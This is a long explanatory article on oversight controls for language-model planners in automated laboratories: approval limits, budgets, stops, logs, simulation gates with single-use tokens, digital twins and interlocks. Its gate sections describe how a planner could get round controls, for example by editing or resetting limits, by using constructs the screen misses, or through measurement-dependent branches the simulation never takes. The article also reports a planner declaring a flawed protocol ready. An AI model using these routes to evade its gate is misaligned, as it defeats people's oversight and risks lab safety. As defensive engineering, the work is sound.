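The researcher was entitled to raise the limit, and doing so caused no harm because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, which the original budget allowed. The problem is that the limit could be raised this way. If the gate refuses a twenty-first injection but any program with database access can change the limit from 20 to 30, the power to authorise injections really belongs to whoever can write to the database. For a planner working against the gate, editing the limit would be easier than getting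 around the check.

Changing a limit needs at least as much protection as using one, because a wrong limit affects every later request rather than just one. In the earlier `add_reagent` example, the gate allowed up to 0.18 mol of unreacted reagent, which could heat the flask to 70 °C. If somebody raised that limit to 0.28 mol to save time, the calculated temperature would rise to 95 °C, above the solvent's boiling point of 80 °C. The gate would check every call correctly against the new limit and still let the solvent boil.

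A safer amendment would go through the same card as the original approval. The planner could draft it, and the card would show the old and new values side by side. After a person with the right authority approved the change, the software would save it as a new version and record who approved it and why. Each later request would carry the number of the version the gate used. The planner's process could read the limits but not write to them. Lowering a limit can be much easier than raising one. Anyone in the laboratory should be able to do it, though the gate then has to recheck jobs already waiting.

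The official route also has to be quick, because people will find another way to make an amendment if approval takes a day. The Toronto researcher worked around the software because it had no button for a reasonable request, not to evade a control.

The same protection should cover anything that acts as a limit, such as the allow-list, a module's ranges or the counter that tracks use of the budget. Resetting a counter from 20 to zero permits 20 more injections without changing the limit. Work outside the campaign can also take total use past the limit. In Toronto, 12 injections didn't count towards the budget: 11 single runs before the campaign's approval and one solvent blank. The instrument therefore made 32 injections, more than even the raised limit of 30. This was harmless because each injection normally used only 0.2 microlitres. If the sample is scarce or the limit protects against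 heat, the gate has to count every use, whether or not it was part of the campaign.

### How the budget changes the planner's choices

Because the researcher asked for every well to be measured, the physical campaign couldn't show whether the planner makes good choices when it can measure only a few. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards with the same planner and checks, but replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored file for whichever well the planner selected. They ran 23 campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. A campaign succeeded if the planner identified E4, which contained the most permanganate, as the best well.

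The planner never succeeded with one or two injections. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it succeeded in all 14. It typically reached E4 at about the seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours of instrument time. The planner's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign for budgets of 8 to 24 injections. Random choice is a weak baseline, as the group acknowledges, and a conventional optimiser might do just as well. The result also comes from a single plate with one clear winner.

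The budget changed the planner's behaviour as well as its stopping point. With 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and didn't reach E4 until the twenty-first, despite instructions to minimise injections. Only one campaign had this budget, so the pattern may not recur. But it's a practical reason to treat the budget as a scientific decision and not enter a generous number for convenience. Raising the limit mid-campaign may also change which experiments the planner runs next.

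### Stopping a campaign

The Toronto room has three ways to stop the planner. Turning off the switch blocks the planner's next attempt to change anything. A Stop button cancels its current turn. The emergency stop revokes its permission to act, blocks further submissions and prevents the watcher from waking it until a person releases the stop. None of them interrupts an injection that has already started.

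Nobody used the Stop button or the emergency stop during the physical campaign, so how well they work in practice is unknown. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested a campaign in which a predefined problem pauses the work and calls a person. These are serious omissions in a system meant to run unattended, because an untested stop may fail when needed.

A test of the emergency stop should check whether it cancels the jobs already waiting, as well as whether it refuses the next request. The instrument's queue can hold 20 runs, which would take about five hours at 15 minutes each. The laboratory should also press the stop while the planner's process has crashed or isn't responding, because part of the stop's check runs in that process. Letting an injection finish is reasonable for this instrument, but it would be a poor rule for a pump adding reagent to a hot flask. There, the laboratory needs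 a module with a safe way to stop and an interlock that doesn't depend on the chat room.

### Keeping a record that people can use

When something goes wrong, the laboratory has to establish what the planner requested, which limits applied and what the instrument did. The Toronto software stores every tool call with its arguments and result, along with the conversations, the plans and a ledger for each well. It attributes each action to a logged-in researcher and to the planner. The planner can't delete records or alter the history of its own calls, so the log can serve as evidence of what it did.

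Experiments are still recorded in one database and conversations and tool calls in another, and people can also run the instrument through the manufacturer's software. The group exported its record of the campaign before the software refused to run B2 again, so that refusal isn't among the 12. The group plans a single log that also covers sample preparation and human interventions. It would need to include changes to limits, with the old and new values. Otherwise, an investigator could find 25 injections and a limit of 30 without discovering that the limit had been 20 that morning.

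A complete log may also be too long for anyone to read. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that reconstructs each run from its records. It matches each line of code to video of the robot and a history of each well, so a scientist can go straight to the step that looks wrong and note what happened. This helps with the next run but can't prevent an accident in the run being reviewed.

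### Reviewing hazards before approval

The Toronto checks cover only operational matters, so a gate of this kind would still let the planner heat the diethyl ether in vial A3 if a researcher had approved the campaign.

The hazard review is best done before the approval card appears, so that the reviewer sees the warnings next to the limits. It should run again whenever an amendment changes a chemical, an amount or a temperature. Increasing the volume of reagent would require another review, but adding injections might not.

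A simple review compares each substance with a list. *ChemCrow* (2023), which gives a language model a set of chemistry tools, looks up a chemical's registry number in international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops the planner at once if there is a match. This rule is sound for those substances and doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it would let diethyl ether through because ether isn't a chemical weapon. Another ChemCrow tool uses a language model to summarise safety data from the public database PubChem.

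Other hazards appear only when substances mix. VERID includes a chemical compatibility matrix and rejects combinations that could react dangerously. A laboratory could build such rules partly from the Chemical Safety Library, where chemists report hazardous reactions. According to C&EN's *Database of hazardous reactions launched*, an entry can include the reagents, the type of hazard, the scale and a warning message, and administrators review submissions. An organisation can download the data and have its electronic notebook display an alert when someone enters a known hazardous combination. The same alert could appear on an approval card.

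A mixture with no library entry may still be dangerous. Stuart (2023), in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, points out that laboratory work is often new, and that the papers chemists use to develop procedures describe its risks poorly. Self-driving laboratories are built to run new experiments, so their planners will often propose mixtures that aren't in any library.

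The review needs a calculation of the heat and gas that the planned quantities could release, as well as the names of the chemicals. Each reaction well in Toronto held 0.2 mL, with 2 micromoles of p-toluidine. The same recipe at 100,000 times the volume would fill a 20-litre reactor, but the list of ingredients would be identical.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent such as El Agente Seguro, which Kang, Leong and colleagues released as a preprint in June 2026. It would assess the hazards before a person approves the campaign limits. The Toronto campaign ran without it, so the results don't show how many dangerous plans this combination would catch. To find out, a laboratory could give the agent a mix of dangerous and harmless plans, including some from its own work, and count missed hazards and false alarms. False alarms matter because people soon learn to click past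 a warning that appears on every card.

Laboratories have good reason to be cautious about any reviewer that is itself a language model. Sun and colleagues point out that laboratory safety takes more than chemical knowledge from text. A model that reads only the plan also can't check what is on the bench. A hazard agent should be able to block a plan or add a warning, but it should not clear an experiment by itself unless it has proved reliable on the laboratory's own kind of work. It should also receive details of the chemicals, amounts and conditions directly from the plan, without the planner's argument that they are safe.

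### Approving every plan or approving limits once

The stricter alternative to campaign limits is for a person to read and approve each plan, along with any code, before it runs. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, believe that the safety problems of self-driving laboratories can be overcome if people remain ultimately accountable and cybersecurity is strong. Approving every plan is the most literal way to keep people accountable, but it's hard to combine with the kind of autonomy that Tobias and Wahab describe for most current self-driving laboratories, which run several cycles and need people only when something unusual happens.

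Individual approval catches mistakes that fixed limits miss. Möller and colleagues cite a campaign to find catalysts in which a language model concentrated on a narrow range of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection revealed. With the same budget of 160 experiments, a team of experts explored more varied recipes and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from the model's two runs. The model's recipes could all have been within any sensible campaign limits.

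Human involvement takes a lot of time, though. In that campaign, people spent 34.7 hours on reasoning, or about 13 minutes per experiment. The model spent about an hour in total and ran experiments at twice the rate. Approving someone else's design might take less than 13 minutes, since that figure includes designing the experiment, but a five-second approval probably isn't much of a check.

Delay is the more obvious drawback of approving each request individually. The longest stretch of the Toronto campaign without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the planner submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each well had needed the researcher's approval, the planner would have requested it about every 39 minutes, and the instrument would have stood idle while the researcher slept. The researcher could have approved a list of 13 wells beforehand, but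 the planner then couldn't have changed the order or repeated a doubtful measurement in response to the results.

This stretch is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that leaving the planner alone was safe. All 12 of the software's refusals had come earlier. Nothing went seriously wrong, so the campaign didn't test whether the planner would ask for help or whether anyone would respond. The stretch is also too short to estimate how often trouble occurs.

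Frequent human approval is less reliable than it sounds because reviewers tire. Suppose one request in 300 is dangerous and a chemist reviews 30 a day. The chemist will see a dangerous request once every ten working days on average, and will have good reason to expect the next request to be safe. Even a fresh reviewer misses things, as the AutoLabs engineer did in overlooking the absence of stirring commands. Software is also better at some checks, such as noticing that a well is already in the queue, and people should not have to do those.

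Reviewers can't rely on the planner's explanations alone, because they may not reflect how it made its choice. Möller and colleagues describe a study by Gupta and colleagues in which randomly shuffling the measured results left a planner's performance almost unchanged. Its choices seemed to come from what it had learned in training rather than from the experiments it had just run. If an explanation cites the last result as a reason to raise the temperature, the reviewer should therefore check that the result supports this.

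Approving code is more practical when the code stays the same for a long time. Möller and colleagues' planner writes one program that repeats the optimisation loop and returns control to the planner when progress needs interpretation. A person could read that program once at the start of the group's five-day flow-chemistry campaign, which covered 23 experiments and raised the yield from 30% to 59%. The approval should apply to the exact text that will run, for instance through a single-use token, because otherwise the planner could change a line after approval. It should also lapse when the planner revises the program, which will sometimes cause delays. In another campaign on a different platform, the same planner found and corrected a measurement fault halfway through, and under this rule it would have had to wait for fresh approval.

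For work like the Toronto screen, it is better to approve the limits once. People had already prepared the reactions, the method was fixed and a bad decision wasted a few minutes of instrument time. The case for doing so is much weaker when the planner's decisions start new reactions, which Liu and colleagues leave for future tests. In that work, a person should approve each new combination of chemicals, each increase in scale and each step that the laboratory can't undo. The planner can still make routine choices between those approvals and collect its proposals for a reviewer to read in the morning.

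One-time approval also needs a definition of "unusual" that doesn't depend on the planner's judgement. A laboratory might pause the campaign after two failed injections in a row, a temperature 5 °C above the prediction or an overdue result. The software should then call a named person and keep the experiment in a safe state until that person answers. The planner shouldn't start an experiment at night if the mixture can't wait safely until morning.

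## Checking a plan in simulation before it runs

Campaign limits are hard to apply to a program the planner has just written. The program may calculate its settings as it runs or send two robots through the same space, and a reviewer can easily miss either problem when reading the code. A laboratory can instead run the program on software models of the instruments and check the commands it produces.

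*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI systems that act on physical equipment, names four kinds of check that laboratories place between a program and the hardware: a verifier, a digital twin (a virtual copy of a particular laboratory), a rule check and an authorization token. Rule checks take little computation and always give the same answer for the same input, as *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) points out, but they don't account for how equipment behaves over time. A simulation starts from the current state, applies the proposed action and calculates the result, though it can find only problems its models include.

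### From a script to a single-use token

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for ion traps at Duke University and the University of Maryland. An ion trap uses electric fields to hold ions (charged atoms) in a vacuum. Lasers cool the ions, change their state and make them glow, and a detector counts the photons. ARTIQ, an open-source control system, times all of this to the nanosecond. The planner, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own ARTIQ programs in Python. The group assumed that the planner isn't malicious but might make mistakes or be misled by text it reads.

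The planner can connect only to the gate, which forwards approved calls to ARTIQ. Suppose it submits a script that sets a laser's frequency and power and switches the laser on for ten microseconds. The gate handles the script in four steps:

1. A syntax screen reads the script without running it. It rejects scripts containing constructs on a forbidden list, such as ones that would let the script control the host computer.
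2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script and lists every hardware operation it would perform, including frequencies, amplitudes, voltages and pulses.
3. The gate compares each operation with the bounds that an operator has set for that particular device. A single value out of range blocks the call.
4. If every value is within its bounds, the gate issues a token, which is a permission to run that exact call once.

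The simulator's list shows the final values, even when the script calculates them from several variables or builds them up in a loop. The token ensures that the script the gate checked is the one that runs, because it no longer matches if the planner changes a line after approval. The planner also can't use the token twice or for another call.

*Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (Riesebos and Brown, 2022) describes a simulator that replaces each device driver with a simplified one that has the same functions. When a script sets a frequency, the simplified driver records the new value and its time without sending a signal. On 14 common experiments, the simulator ran 6.9 times faster on average than the hardware, mostly because it doesn't wait through the delays in the experiments. That speed makes it practical to simulate every new script.

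With its simplified drivers, the simulator also accepts some Python that the real compiler would reject, and it can't reliably predict when the hardware would fall behind schedule. Either problem would normally stop a script with an error, but stopping halfway can leave devices in whatever state they had reached.

Some equipment needs stricter treatment. The operator has marked the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber as denied, so any script that uses it fails the check. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs outside ARTIQ and is not simulated, so the planner has no interface to it. A waveform generator that the planner used to cancel magnetic noise is also not simulated, and calls to it need a token from a person. A person's token can allow a set number of repeats, so it is more convenient but less strict than an automatic one.

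### When the simulator gives no verdict

The gate fails closed. If the simulation computer is unreachable, or a script uses a device for which nobody has set bounds, the gate refuses the call and refers it to a person. The token makes this behaviour much easier to guarantee because a call cannot run without one. If the simulator crashes, no token appears and the call does not run. If the checker only sent a message to stop bad commands, a crash would let every command through.

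Failing closed can cause harm when an experiment is already under way. If a flask is overheating and the simulation computer is down, the planner's request for more cooling has to wait for a person, just like a request for more heat. A laboratory should therefore choose in advance a few commands that make the equipment safe and don't depend on the simulator. It has to choose them separately for each device, because switching something off isn't always harmless. For example, turning off the trap's electric field releases all the ions.

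### The results of 1,932 test scripts

Wang and colleagues then attacked their own gate, dropping the assumption that the planner is well-meaning. They used the Maryland system, with its control hardware running but no ions in use. A language model or a person wrote each of 1,932 scripts and predicted how the gate should respond. About 250 further tests targeted internal parts of the gate, such as its handling of tokens.

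The gate approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in the set. It rejected every intended action beyond a configured limit, whether the script set the value directly or accumulated it over a loop. All attempts to reuse a token, transfer it to another tool, or forge or erase the log failed.

The gate did not wrongly refuse any of the 631 scripts, which is encouraging. But the scripts were the kind of routine work it was built for, so they provide little evidence of how often it would refuse an unusual but harmless experiment.

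QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary by the Maryland laboratory, states that the gate correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. That is true only of what the gate is designed to check. It also approved scripts that fell outside its protection, and Wang and colleagues sort these into seven classes:

| What the automatic check doesn't cover | Who or what has to cover it |
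|---|---|
| Devices that the operator hasn't declared | The operator |
| Settings left over from an earlier experiment | The earlier script's review, or the operator |
| Missing or wrong limits, including combined limits | The operator |
| Approvals stored before someone tightened a limit | The operator |
| Forbidden operations that the syntax screen doesn't recognise | An allow-list in place of the forbidden list |
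| Device features that the simulator doesn't reproduce | Better device models |
| A separate execution path that bypasses review | A planned redesign |

The group regards the first four as deliberate divisions of responsibility and the last three as open gaps. This distinction helps decide who should fix what, but either kind can damage an instrument. The gate will enforce a combined limit only if an operator has thought of it. Without one, several laser channels can each stay within their limits while their combined power in one beam is too high, and permitted amounts of reagent and solvent could together overheat the flask.

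The paper is also inconsistent about the first class. According to its description of the gate, calls to undeclared devices are blocked and referred to a person, but according to its list of boundaries, undeclared channels pass. A laboratory that adopts the software should test this case before relying on it.

Replacing the forbidden list with an allow-list would probably disrupt little of this laboratory's work. The 631 calibration scripts used only plain, direct calls, while every script that evaded the check contained something else. The allow-list would sometimes refuse harmless code that nobody had listed yet, but that is better than letting harmful code through.

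### One branch out of 1,024

The gate's main limitation is with scripts that choose their next step based on a measurement. When a laser shines on an ion, the ion either glows or stays dark, depending on its state. A script might apply a strong pulse only if the ion glows. In the gate's simulation, the photon count is always zero, so the ion is always dark. The strong pulse never appears in the list of operations, so the gate can't check it against the limit.

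The number of possible paths grows quickly. One measurement with two outcomes gives two paths, and a second measurement can split each of those in two. With *n* such measurements there are up to

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

paths, which is 1,024 for ten measurements and 1,048,576 for twenty. The gate sees one of them. If each path took a second to simulate, ten measurements would need 17 minutes and twenty would need 12 days.

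The laboratory doesn't always have to simulate every path. Suppose a plan reads the thermometer in vial A3 ten times and raises the heater's setpoint by 5 °C whenever the reading is low. If the simulated thermometer always reads high enough, the setpoint stays at its initial 60 °C and the plan passes. If it always reads low, the setpoint reaches 110 °C. The other 1,022 paths end between these values, so two runs are enough to find the maximum. The ion-trap simulator would allow something similar, since Riesebos and Brown say testers can choose what a simulated detector returns.

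Two runs aren't enough when one decision leads to another. A dangerous step might happen only if the first reading is low and the second is high, a combination neither run would include. A loop that repeats until a measurement reaches some value is even harder to check, because the number of possible paths isn't fixed in advance. Capping the number of repeats would at least make the number of paths finite.

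Wang and colleagues mostly avoid the problem. The syntax screen rejects scripts in which it detects a decision based on a measurement, and the gate guarantees safety only for scripts whose operations don't depend on measurements. These restrictions didn't hinder their calibrations, which were fixed sweeps through a range of settings. The planner read the results after each script finished, then wrote the next one.

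Many chemistry experiments are slow enough to work the same way. The planner can heat A3, read the temperature and submit the next step as a new request, which the gate checks against the new conditions. An experiment that requires a response within a fraction of a second instead needs a tested module that contains the decision, with limits that apply while the module runs.

### PRISM and the movement of robots

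The ion-trap simulator has no moving parts to model, but in many laboratories the first failure is a robot collision. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory in which language models turn an English description of an experiment into robot commands and a digital twin tests them. The digital twin uses the same orchestration software as the real laboratory, and only the modules that connect that software to the robots are different.

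The digital twin reports unexpected collisions, missing plates and positions an arm can't reach. When the twin finds an error, the orchestrator stops the run, just as it would on the bench. The language model receives an English description of the problem and tries again.

One test case was qPCR, which copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling and measures the growing amount by fluorescence. Six models each wrote the robot commands. Five omitted the commands to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting a plate, so on a real bench the robot arm would have pushed the plate against a closed device. GPT-5's commands passed on the first attempt, and the other models needed two or three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the instance of the error that the simulation reported, then failed at the next one.

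The smallest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, passed after three attempts with a serious mistake still in its protocol. The protocol didn't include removing the seal from the plate before the fluorescence measurement. A sealed plate fits into the reader, so the twin detected no error, and a researcher had to point out the missing step.

Hsu and colleagues also switched off the twin and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its own protocol for two plates. The model corrected a step that would have put both plates in the reader at once, then fixed a second conflict that this correction had created. It declared the protocol ready, but the protocol still inserted plates into closed devices and turned some plates the wrong way round. The test covered only one model and one deliberately difficult plan, but like the AutoLabs results, it suggests that a planner's own review guarantees little.

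A qPCR protocol from PRISM then ran on the real robots from start to finish without help. The test wells showed strong amplification, the control wells stayed at baseline, and the readings were consistent with a scientist's manual run. This shows that the whole process can work, but not how often protocols that pass simulation will fail on the bench.

The second test case, Cell Painting, uses fluorescent dyes to stain different parts of a cell. Every model's robot commands passed the twin on the first attempt, but the protocol never ran on the robots because the laboratory had no automatic plate washer or suitable microscope. A biologist reviewed the steps instead. The perfect score is limited evidence that the protocol would work. Hsu and colleagues explain that most of the difficulty lies in the liquid handling, with fewer robots to coordinate than in qPCR. The twin doesn't simulate liquids,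 chemical reactions or living cells, so it couldn't detect cells washing off the plate or a dye failing to stain them.

### How a simulated workflow can mislead

When a plan passes simulation and then fails, the most common reason is physics that the simulation left out. A twin like PRISM's would represent the diethyl ether in A3 only as a vial with the right shape in the right place. *EnvTrace* (2025), which tests code for X-ray beamlines, similarly tracks changes in the instrument's settings but doesn't predict the X-ray data. A plan can also produce a wrong result even when every setting is correct. In the ion-trap work, an operator had to point out flaws in the planner's curve fits that would have made the magnetic-noise correction look better than it was.

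Simulations can include some of the missing physics. *MATTERIX* (2026), a digital twin for chemistry laboratories, is meant for exploring new conditions where its models of fluids or reaction rates are reasonably accurate. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that builds its own digital twin from photographs, documentation and trials. For a flow-chemistry robot, the planner used sensor measurements to calibrate a model of how liquid moves through the tubing. In 12 new tests lasting 5 to 10 minutes each, the model predicted the liquid's arrival to within 1.4 seconds. All 12 tests used only acetonitrile as the solvent, with the reaction lamp off. The model would need separate tests for a thicker liquid or a reaction that gives off gas.

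Simulated sensors are usually more reliable than real ones. They return whatever their programmer chose, such as a photon count of zero, and they can't slip out of the vial. The Toronto simulator returned stored measurements, so none of its injections could fail. Real devices can also fail without reporting an error. Bai and colleagues found some failures of this kind, which left the planner with no way to determine whether a step had worked.

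A plate on the bench may not be exactly where the simulation places it, and the robot's estimate of its own position may also be slightly off. Bai and colleagues could often transfer the movements that carried a plate across the room directly from the digital twin. The movements for gripping and inserting the plate were harder to transfer. Loading one into a liquid chromatograph had to be accurate to within a millimetre, and the robot needed force sensors to guide the plate in.

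A plan that was correct when checked may also be wrong by the time it runs. VERID, the Google system described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, reduces this risk by starting each simulation from a copy of its current record of the deck, including the volume in each well and the remaining pipette tips. VERID checks the commands against the record again immediately before sending them.

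Bai and colleagues also simulated a 236-command protocol for making quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor particles. They then recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and the software refused to run any other version. The software also confirmed that the equipment was idle before starting and recorded the device's state before each command. These checks don't detect vials that a colleague has swapped by hand.

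A script's approval can become outdated when the limits change, as well as when the laboratory does. To save time, the ion-trap gate records which scripts have passed and gives an identical script a new token without simulating it again. If an operator lowers a laser's maximum power, a script that passed earlier can still run at the old power until the operator cancels its stored approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accept this because simulating every stored script after each change would take too long. Storing each script's list of operations as well might avoid the problem. The gate could then check the list against the new limits whenever the planner resubmits the script, which should be much quicker than another simulation.

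The most dangerous mistake is to believe a test is isolated from the real instruments when it isn't. In Bai and colleagues' system, a simulated device accepts the same commands as the physical one, and only the network address determines which one responds. This makes the simulation more faithful, but one wrong address could send a test's commands to the physical device. The same system has AI agents invent hazardous situations in the simulation to see what would go wrong. If somebody left a real heater's address in the settings, a test of what happens at 200 °C would heat the real vial.

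Bai and colleagues don't report such an accident, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on a setting to prevent one. The computer that runs the simulation should have no network connection to the instruments and no credentials for them. The gate should require a token for every hardware command, including any that a test sends by mistake. Before the first hazardous test, someone can send a harmless command, such as switching on an indicator light, and check that nothing in the laboratory responds. A working interlock may still limit the damage from an accident.

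### Errors that repeat on every run

Repeating a plan that has passed in simulation and worked once on the bench reveals random faults, such as an occasional air bubble or a plate that sometimes slips, but not errors that are the same each time, such as a wrong bottle on a port, a faulty unit conversion or a badly calibrated pump. Rerunning the simulation with the same inputs is even less informative, because it will return the same result.

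The VERID team found two such errors using food dyes and water. In the first, the planner was diluting dyes across a plate in steps that should each have halved the concentration. The robot dispensed and mixed at the bottom of each well, where the dense dye stayed. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. At 1.45 per step, five steps give a dilution of about 6 instead of 32, and repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error.

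The one visible warning was that supposedly identical rows differed from each other, because some tips pressed against the bottom of the well and became partly blocked. The planner suggested poor mixing as a possible cause, and a person found the blocked tips by watching a video of the wells from the side. When the robot dispensed 1.5 mm above the bottom and mixed through the full depth of the liquid, the average factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

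The second error arose after the simulator correctly rejected a move. The planner had tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together, but the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The planner then mixed the dye with seven tips and left the eighth dry. In the measurements that followed, the eighth channel read 28% to 47% lower than the others, as if its pipette were faulty.

The eighth channel was the accurate one. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which added about 4.9 microlitres to 12-microlitre transfers. VERID's simulator tracks volumes but didn't model this film, so it approved a workaround that introduced a new error. Repeating the run, however many times, would have made the eighth pipette look defective. The planner found the cause when it left the first tip dry instead of the eighth and the low reading moved to the first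 channel.

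## Physical interlocks and how they fail

A plan can pass simulation and still overheat a flask, for instance if the thermometer slips out of the liquid halfway through the run. All the checks on the plan are finished by then, so protection has to come from something that acts while the heater is on.

If a heater should never bring its flask above 80 °C, a software limit in the driver can reject a setpoint of 90 °C. The limit only checks the commanded値 setpoint, so it does nothing if the flask overheats at a permitted one. A runtime monitor reads the temperature repeatedly and turns down the power as the flask gets close to 80 °C. It needs a working thermometer, a working computer and a heater that responds to its commands. A properly built interlock needs none of these. A thermal cut-out, for example, has its own temperature sensor and its own switch in the heater's power line. At 85 °C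 the switch opens and the heater loses power, whatever the software commands.

### Hard stops at a beamline, and an oven the planner can't reach

*Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (Chan, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with protection at several levels. It works at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, where circulating electrons produce intense X-rays. A user might request a manganese absorption scan, which measures how strongly a sample absorbs X-rays around manganese's characteristic energy. The planner builds the scan from a fixed menu of operations. A queue server then runs it through the beamline's existing control system.

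If someone asks for the manganese scan at 25 keV, the planner looks up the right energy, about 6.54 keV, in a reference database and proposes a corrected scan. The software can then require the user to approve it. The control system separately enforces motor limits and energy ranges and checks that devices are available. Below that, the motor controllers have limits, and there are hard stops, which are solid blocks that a moving part can't pass.

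These levels catch different errors. The beamline covers 2.45 to 12 keV, so the control system should refuse a request for 25 keV even if the planner misses the mistake. If the planner scans cobalt at 7.71 keV instead of manganese, the energy is within range, and only the planner's own check or the user can catch the error. A hard stop matters when the software has the wrong information. If a motor's position reading is off by 5 mm, the planner and the control system both use the wrong position and let the motor travel too far. The hard stop still blocks the motor because it doesn't use a position reading. Chan and colleagues put limits in the motor controller at the same level as hard stops, but these limits are less certain to work because they usually compare a reading with a stored number.

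The beamline demonstrations mostly concern the planner. Its scans of five metals showed absorption edges at the expected energies, and preparing them took about one minute, compared with four for an experienced user. Chan and colleagues report no trial in which a motor ran into its limits, so confidence in the bottom level rests on the beamline's ordinary engineering.

In Wang and colleagues' ion trap, the planner has no interface to the atom oven, which is heated by a bench power supply on a separate serial link. Somebody would have to write new software to give the planner control of the oven. The trap's oxygen valve has weaker protection, because only an entry in a configuration file keeps the gate from opening it, and one wrong edit could make it available to the planner. The planner's channel to the gate has no command shell or port forwarding, so the planner can't easily find another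 route.

A missing interface doesn't protect the oven from a student who enters the wrong current or a power supply that sticks at full output, so the oven still needs its own interlock.

### Safe-SDL's transactions

*Safe-SDL* combines checks before a step with control during it. It treats each physical operation as a transaction, as a database does with a bank transfer. For a request to heat a flask, the sequence would be:

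1. **Create.** The planner requests a new temperature, and the software logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
2. **Read.** The software locks the heater against other users and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo.** A digital twin simulates the whole path to the target, because a flask can start and finish at safe temperatures and still exceed the limit in between.
4. **Test.** The software compares the simulated path with the laboratory's limits, allowing for uncertainty in the model.
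5. **Do.** The heater starts. If the measurements depart too far from the prediction, the software aborts the step.
6. **Confirm.** Once sensors show that the flask has reached its target, the software releases the lock.

After a failure at the test, execution or confirmation stage, the operation goes into an "aborted" state and stays there until someone acknowledges the failure and analyses its cause. This rule, which is also a good one for interlocks, prevents the planner from simply trying again.

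The comparison with a database does not hold after a failure. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback", but irreversible steps such as adding a reagent cannot be undone.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the sequence with an example in which a planner proposes injecting a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, and the software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. The paper calls this a documented intervention but presents it as an illustrated timeline and leaves deployment results to later versions, so the example is better read as an explanation of the design than as evidence that it works.

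### A heater with a control barrier function

*Safe-SDL* proposes a control barrier function for the "Do" step. This is a mathematical condition that restricts how fast a system may approach a limit. The framework's controller applies it throughout the step, making the smallest correction needed.

An invented heater shows how this works. Let *T* be the temperature of the flask in °C and *u* the heater's power, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). With time in seconds,

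d*T*/d*t* = −(*T* − 25)/600 + 0.5*u*.

The first term is the heat lost to a room at 25 °C, and the second is the heat supplied. At full power the flask would settle at 325 °C, where the two terms balance.

The safety function is the distance from the limit, *h* = 80 − *T*. It is positive while the flask is below 80 °C and zero at the limit. The barrier condition says that *h* may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

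d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.01*h*, which for this heater means d*T*/d*t* ≤ 0.01*h*.

At 75 °C, *h* is 5, so the flask may warm by at most 0.05 K per second. Heat loss cools it by 50/600 = 0.083 K per second, so the heater may supply up to 0.05 + 0.083 = 0.133 K per second. Dividing by 0.5 gives a maximum *u* of 0.27. If the planner requests full power, the controller cuts *u* from 1 to about 0.27. A request for 0.2 would go through unchanged.

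As the flask warms, the permitted rate falls towards zero. Starting from 75 °C, the temperature cannot exceed 80 − 5e^(−0.01*t*), which approaches 80 °C without reaching it.

The constant 0.01 is a design choice that makes the controller start reducing full power at only 31 °C, which is safe but slow. A constant of 0.05 would allow full power until about 72 °C, but the heater would then have to respond much more quickly. *Safe-SDL* recommends matching the constant to what the equipment can do.

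A laboratory has more than one limit, so each limit gets its own function and the controller has to satisfy all the conditions together, which isn't always possible. If a reaction in this flask released enough heat to warm it by more than 0.092 K per second, the flask would pass 80 °C even with the heater off. Both the controller and a cut-out would need a way to cool the flask, because cutting power to the heater doesn't stop a reaction.

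### When the thermometer reads 10 K low

The guarantee also depends on the controller's model and measurements being right. Errors in the model do less damage here than errors in the measurements. If the heater is 20% stronger than in the model, the flask overshoots, but the thermometer shows this, so the controller cuts the power further and the temperature settles at about 81.6 °C.

A thermometer error is worse because nothing corrects it. If the thermometer reads 10 K low, the controller receives 70 °C when the flask is at 80 °C. The flask keeps warming and levels off at about 88 °C. It doesn't quite reach 90 °C because the controller also underestimates the heat loss and supplies slightly less power to replace it. A controller that measured the warming rate directly would let the flask approach 90 °C.

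If the thermometer falls out of the flask and reads 25 °C, the controller allows full power. A flask at 75 °C would then reach 100 °C in about a minute.

Zhang and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that would catch some of these faults. It tracks several margins, such as the distance to a temperature limit, a robot's contact force and its clearance from protected labware. It divides each margin by its own fixed scale and acts on the smallest result. For example, a flask 5 K below its limit scores 0.5 on a 10 K scale, and a robot arm with 2 mm of clearance scores 0.1 on a 20 mm scale, so the monitor uses 0.1. If that value falls below a set threshold, or a reading is invalid or out of date, the monitor blocks pending commands and starts a safe response. It runs separately from the planner and keeps running during long waits.

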